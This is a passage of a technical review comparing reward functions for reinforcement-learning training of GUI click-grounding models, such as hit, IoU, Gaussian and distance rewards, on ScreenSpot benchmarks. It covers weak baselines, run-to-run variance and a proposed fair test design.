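Several groups have trained the same model with two or more rewards, and their results seem to conflict. Dense rewards beat the hit reward by 4 to 12 points in three papers and did no better in three others. Most of these models click on the full screenshot, but the model in *GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first crops and searches it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

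| Test | Starting model | Training | Benchmark | Hit | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 100,000 examples | ScreenSpot-v2 | 87.4 | IoU above 0.5: 85.8; hit + IoU: 86.5; Gaussian: 93.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, probably 7B | 3,200 examples | ScreenSpot | 74.4 | squared distance: 85.5; exponential distance: 85.9 |
| Yuan, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3,018 examples | ScreenSpot-Pro | 35.8 | squared distance: 40.0 |
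| *GuirlVG* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,000 examples | ScreenSpot | 83.4 | IoU above 0.5: 79.9; IoU: 81.6; within 80 pixels: 82.7 |
| Lei and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 400 steps | ScreenSpot-Pro | – | centre bonus: marginally lower |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | – | – | – | dense rewards: similar |

### The conflict is smaller than it looks

*GuirlVG* found the hit reward best of the four it tested, but only one of the other three, continuous IoU, is dense. The remaining two are all-or-nothing. One gives 1 for an IoU above 0.5, and the other gives 1 for a click within 80 pixels of the target's centre. The model predicted boxes for the two IoU rewards, which need them, and points for the other two, so the hit reward's 1.8-point lead over continuous IoU may come from the output format. When both runs predicted boxes, continuous IoU scored 1.7 points higher than thresholded IoU.

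The model scored only 0.7 points lower with the 80-pixel reward than with the hit reward, or about nine instructions out of 1,272. This is surprising because the 80-pixel reward accepts click C, which misses the settings button, and around a 16 × 16 icon it accepts an area almost 80 times the size of the icon. In a search bar 600 pixels wide, it rejects most of the clicks that would work. *GuirlVG* chose 80 pixels because that threshold performed best, so the comparison slightly favors this reward. Still, a crude reward may be good enough if the model usually clicks near the middle of the element it picks.

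Lei and colleagues tested a bonus for central clicks. They measure the distance *d* as UI-AGILE does, so it is 0 at the centre of the target box and 1 on its border:

*reward* = 1 + *maximum bonus* × (1 − *d*)^*γ* for a hit, and 0 for a miss,

where *γ* is at least 1 and sets how sharply the bonus peaks. With a maximum bonus of 1 and *γ* at 1, click A earns 2.00, click B earns 1.10, and C and D earn nothing. The model had first gone through supervised training on 2,561 examples of tool use, in which it learned to crop a rectangle, take a quarter of the image or search for a colour. Once training had levelled off, the run with the centre bonus was marginally less accurate than the run with the plain hit reward.

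This test gives no evidence about partial credit for misses, because a miss earns 0 either way. It also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding central clicks. In the final GUI-Spotlight recipe, the reward for the final click is one of five and has a weight of 0.30, and the other four score the tool calls and the format. A centre bonus therefore also makes the final click count for more relative to the tools, which could explain a small loss. Changing the balance between two of the tool rewards substantially affected accuracy.

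Zhou and colleagues report that dense rewards performed similarly to the hit reward for MAI-UI, but they give no scores and don't say which dense rewards they tried. The models had already had supervised training on grounding, so there were probably few prompts on which every click missed.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that giving credit for misses matters more than favouring clicks near the centre. Their full Gaussian reward scored 5.9 points more than the hit reward, but a version that gave no credit for misses scored only 1.0 point more. The evidence on central clicks is mixed, though, because UI-AGILE gained a few points on ScreenSpot-Pro from grading hits by how central they were.

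### Four explanations that don't fit

Partial credit should help most when the model rarely hits. But the scores that the papers list for the untrained models don't follow this pattern:

| Test | Untrained model | Best dense reward compared with hit |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 88.8% | +5.9 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | 84.7% | +11.5 points |
| *GuirlVG* | 72.6% | −1.8 points |
| Yuan, Zhang and colleagues | 26.8% | +4.2 points |

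The two largest gains came from models that supposedly started with high scores. But training depends on the hit rate on the training prompts, which can be much lower. In Zeng and colleagues' sampling test, the 7-billion-parameter model missed the target in all 32 attempts on about 22% of prompts. A model that hits 84.7% of targets in one attempt should not hit fewer in 32, so either those prompts were harder than ScreenSpot or the wording of the instructions made the model less accurate.

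Tang and colleagues' scores by type of target don't show clearly whether partial credit helps more with hard targets. The Gaussian reward's biggest lead was on desktop icons, where the model trained with it scored 89.3% and the hit-trained model scored 72.1%. That fits the idea that partial credit helps with hard targets, but there was also more room for improvement on icons. The Gaussian-trained model made 62% fewer errors than the hit-trained model on desktop icons and 59% fewer on desktop text, which is much easier.

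The papers may also disagree because they filtered their prompts differently, but two findings count against this. In Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' test, the distance reward led by the same amount with and without filtering. Zeng and colleagues and *GuirlVG* both sampled their training data at random, without filtering by difficulty, and reached opposite results. No one has compared the rewards after removing the prompts that the model never solves, which should weaken the case for partial credit.

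Whether the model predicts a box or a point doesn't explain the conflict either. Dense rewards won in Tang and colleagues' test, where the model always predicted a box, and in the two tests of distance rewards, where it always predicted a point.

Finally, a dense reward might only speed up learning, in which case its lead should shrink in longer runs. The published results show no such trend. The dense reward still led after Yuan, Zhang and colleagues went through their examples ten times, and after Tang and colleagues went through about 100,000 examples once. But these runs differ in almost everything else, so comparing accuracy throughout training for both rewards, from the same starting model, would be better evidence.

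### Weak baselines

The hit reward did suspiciously badly in the two tests with the largest gains. Tang and colleagues list their hit-trained model at 87.4% and the untrained model at 88.8%. Zeng and colleagues list their hit-trained model at 74.4% and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 84.7%.

Tang and colleagues trained only the 7-billion-parameter model, so the first comparison is between the right models. Zeng and colleagues don't state which model they used in their test of rewards, but it was almost certainly the 7-billion-parameter one. Their complete method scored 88.1% in that test, and in their main results it scored 88.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 82.1% with the 3-billion one.

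When a trained model scores below the figure listed for the untrained model, training may have made it worse, or the untrained model may have scored below that figure under the researchers' own prompt. Tang and colleagues' runs with random rewards help show which happened in their case. Random rewards carry no information about where to click, so the early scores in those runs show roughly how well the model did before training changed it much. Those runs began at 90.6% and 88.6%, close to the listed 88.8%, so the hit reward probably did make the model slightly worse. The hit-reward run also finished below the run that used random numbers between 0 and 1 as rewards, which ended at 87.9%.

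A hit reward contains information, so it should do better than random numbers. One possible reason it did not is errors in the labels. A model trained with a hit reward learns only from groups that contain both hits and misses. Once the model gets most prompts right, many of the remaining mixed groups are likely to have inaccurate boxes or ambiguous instructions. The settings may also have suited the Gaussian reward better. Tang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

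The starting score of Zeng and colleagues' model is uncertain. *GuirlVG* measured only 72.6% on ScreenSpot for untrained Qwen2.5-VL, and if Zeng and colleagues' model started there, the hit reward improved it slightly. But the scores by platform suggest that something went wrong in training with the hit reward. The hit-trained model scored 86.7% on mobile screens but only 61.7% on web pages, where the model trained with the exponential reward scored 84.6%. Web pages account for about two thirds of the overall gap between the two models. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report 85.4% for the untrained model on the web part of ScreenSpot-v2, which is nearly the same test.

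Other models of this kind trained with a hit reward have scored far above 74.4%. With a weaker KL penalty and the screenshot's resolution added to the test prompt, *GuirlVG* reached 88.0% on ScreenSpot and 90.9% on ScreenSpot-v2 after 2,000 examples. Zeng and colleagues' complete method, with its distance reward and selection of answers, reached 88.3% and 91.0% after 3,200. These results don't establish which reward is better, because the methods differ in other ways.

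Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' test on filtered data doesn't have this problem. Their model trained with the hit reward scored 35.8%, 9 points above the untrained model, so that reward clearly worked. The distance reward still added 4.2 points. That gain is smaller than those in the other two papers, but it is better evidence for partial credit.

### What finished models can't show

Tang and colleagues also compare their finished model, GUI-G2, with SE-GUI, which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues trained with a distance reward. GUI-G2 scores 3.8 points higher on ScreenSpot and 3.0 higher on ScreenSpot-v2. Tang and colleagues present this as evidence that Gaussian rewards are better than distance rewards.

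On ScreenSpot-Pro, however, the two models are practically tied at 47.5% and 47.3%, a difference of about three instructions out of 1,581. These scores don't establish which reward is better, or that the distance reward needs less data, because the training differed in other ways. GUI-G2 used about 33 times as many examples, but SE-GUI's had passed a strict filter, and it trained on them repeatedly. In later stages, SE-GUI also ignored examples on which the model's attention was not on the target. Those stages raised its score from 40.0% to 46.6% by the third, with no change to the reward. This 6.6-point gain is larger than the 4.2 points it gained from replacing the hit reward.

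The advertised leads of SE-GUI and GUI-G2 over UI-TARS-72B, 24.2% and 24.7%, are relative improvements. In percentage points, the leads are 9.2 and 9.4. The gaps in the table of tests are also in percentage points, so they aren't comparable with the advertised figures.

Gains over an untrained model can be even more misleading. Zeng and colleagues report that training raised their 3-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-v2 from 46.9% to 85.5%, a gain of 38.6 points. Tang and colleagues list the same untrained model at 80.9%, which would make the gain 4.6 points.

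### Rewarding any click that works

The rewards so far all score a click by its position relative to one labelled box, but an interface often has several ways to do the same thing. If the box covers only a gear icon, but the word "Settings" beside it opens the same page, a click on the word scores 0 even though it does what the user asked.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, tested whether training should give credit for such clicks. They count a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the labelled target. Their software clicks about 1,000 points on a page in a real browser and records what each click does, such as opening a link, submitting a form or moving the cursor to a text field. It blocks any request that would change data on the server and reloads the page after each click that has an effect.

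The data come from two web applications, the code-hosting site Gitea and an online shop built with the Oscar framework. On Gitea, 17.7% of working targets had either a place outside the labelled box where a click had the same effect or a part of the box where a click did nothing. In the shop, 31.2% did. Most of these cases were duplicates, such as a product's picture and title linking to the same page. In others, a click on a text label selected the field next to it.

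Yuan, Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 Gitea examples with GRPO, using eight samples per prompt. In about a fifth of the examples, at least one other element had the same effect as the labelled one. One version of the training rewarded only clicks in the labelled box, and another also rewarded clicks in the boxes of equivalent elements. A third used GUI-Libra, which keeps the labelled box but adds a small KL penalty and adjusts negative advantages according to how often the model succeeds. They trained each version with three random seeds, keeping the data, its order and all other settings the same.

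The table shows average accuracy over the three seeds. On Gitea and in the shop, any click with the right effect counts as correct. On the other two test sets, only clicks in the labelled box count.

| Reward | Gitea, new page layouts | Oscar shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Labelled box | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Any click with the right effect | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
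| GUI-Libra | 84.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 86.7 |
| Right effect minus labelled box | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.23 |

The average differences between the two main rewards are all below a quarter of a point. With either reward, training improved the model on three of the test sets and made it about a point worse on the shop test.

The individual runs on ScreenSpot-v2 look quite different:

| Seed | Labelled box | Right effect | Difference |
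|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 79.95 | 81.37 | +1.42 |
| 43 | 81.29 | 81.05 | −0.24 |
| 44 | 80.19 | 78.77 | −1.42 |

The researchers could have reported that the new reward was significantly better (*p* = 0.03) if they had used only seed 42, or significantly worse (*p* = 0.02) if they had used only seed 44. Each test is valid for the two models it compares, but it accounts only for the limited number of test items, so it doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result.

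The extra credit may have made so little difference because the model had almost nothing to learn from it. On the 96 test items where the instruction matched several elements with the same effect, the untrained model already clicked one of them 92% of the time, and every trained model did so 100% of the time. The trained models clicked the labelled element only 27% to 29% of the time, so the labelled-box reward must often have penalized good clicks of this kind. But if no consistent rule determines which element has the label, those penalties push the model in different directions and largely cancel out.

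A larger model or a longer training run might benefit more from the extra credit. The experiment also covers only single clicks on web pages. For now, it gives developers little reason to build a map of equivalent elements for training.

Equivalent elements matter more when measuring accuracy. Among the clicks scored as misses for three strong models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about one in five on Gitea and one in three in the shop actually worked. ScreenSpot-v2 uses screenshots that can't respond to clicks, so people judged a sample of misses from 11 models. By their judgment, 14.4% of the misses on web pages would have had the right effect, compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screens. Correcting for this raises the models' scores by an estimated 0.2 to 1.8 points and cuts the right-effect reward's lead with seed 42 from 1.42 to 0.70 points.

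### How large a gap has to be

Yuan, Yao and colleagues' six runs, three with each of the two main rewards, give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Scores on ScreenSpot-v2 from runs with the same reward have a pooled standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so single runs with two equally good rewards would differ by more than 3 points about one time in 20. Six runs are too few to establish this 3-point threshold precisely, and it may be lower in other set-ups. It would be about 1.2 points if runs varied only as much as the most variable runs in GUI-AC.

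By this standard, several gaps in the table of tests mean very little. Zeng and colleagues' exponential reward beat the squared one by 0.4 points, and *GuirlVG*'s hit reward beat the 80-pixel reward by 0.7. The three all-or-nothing rewards in Tang and colleagues' test scored within 1.6 points of one another. The 1.8-point gap in *GuirlVG* between the hit reward and continuous IoU could also be chance, particularly since a small change in group size moved the score there by 3.5 points.

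The gains of 5.9 and 11.5 points from dense rewards are too large to be explained by variation between runs. But repeating the runs would not correct a weak baseline, because a setting that harms the hit reward would harm it with every seed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' 4.2-point gain is on a different benchmark, whose variation between runs is unknown, but it is more convincing because it appeared on two datasets.

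The same problem affects other work in the field. Yuan, Yao and colleagues collected 58 comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2 between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size. The median gap was 1.15 points. The new model led in 38 comparisons, and in 21 of those its lead was no larger than the 1.42-point lead that reversed with a different seed. None of the 29 papers they examined reported how much results on this benchmark varied between runs.

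### A fair test

A better test would separate credit for near misses from a preference for the centre, which most dense rewards combine. Four rewards are enough:

| | Misses earn nothing | Near misses earn partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| All hits earn the same | hit reward | hit bonus, with credit that falls with distance from the edge |
| Central hits earn more | hit reward with a centre bonus | hit bonus, with credit that falls with distance from the centre |

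The hit bonus should be large enough that every hit scores higher than every miss. Otherwise the test would also measure the effect of ranking some misses above hits. The rest of the test could work as follows:

1. Start from two models, one that rarely hits small targets and one that often does. Measure both before training, with the same prompt and the same way of reading coordinates as in the final test.
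2. Give every run the same examples in the same order. Sample each prompt 16 times beforehand to find its starting hit rate, and keep the prompts that the model never solves, where partial credit should help most.
3. Have the model predict a point in every run. A box reward needs a separate test in which every run predicts a box.
4. Spend the same effort on tuning the learning rate and KL penalty for each reward, using screenshots that are not in the benchmarks. In *GuirlVG*, changing only the KL penalty raised the hit reward's score from 83.4% to 87.4%, a larger difference than any between its rewards.
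5. Train until accuracy levels off and record it along the way, to distinguish a reward that teaches faster from one that ends with a better model. Record the share of uniform groups as well.
6. Repeat every run with several seeds and report all the scores. If runs vary by 1.1 points, it takes about five runs per reward to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and about 20 to detect a 1-point difference. This is affordable for small models, since each of Yuan, Yao and colleagues' runs took about an hour on eight consumer graphics cards.
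7. Compare the models item by item and give an interval for the difference. For three pairs of strong models on ScreenSpot-v2, this interval was about 1.3 to 1.5 points either way, even without any variation from training. On web pages, also report how many clicks outside the box would have worked.
8. Report accuracy by target size, measured in the image that the model receives. Published comparisons usually split the results by platform, by software or into text and icons, but an icon can be large and a text link can be tiny. Groups of about 400 targets would be large enough to reveal big differences, though each group's score could still be off by about 5 points. If partial credit helps because small targets produce too few hits, its lead should be largest on the smallest targets and close to zero on large buttons.
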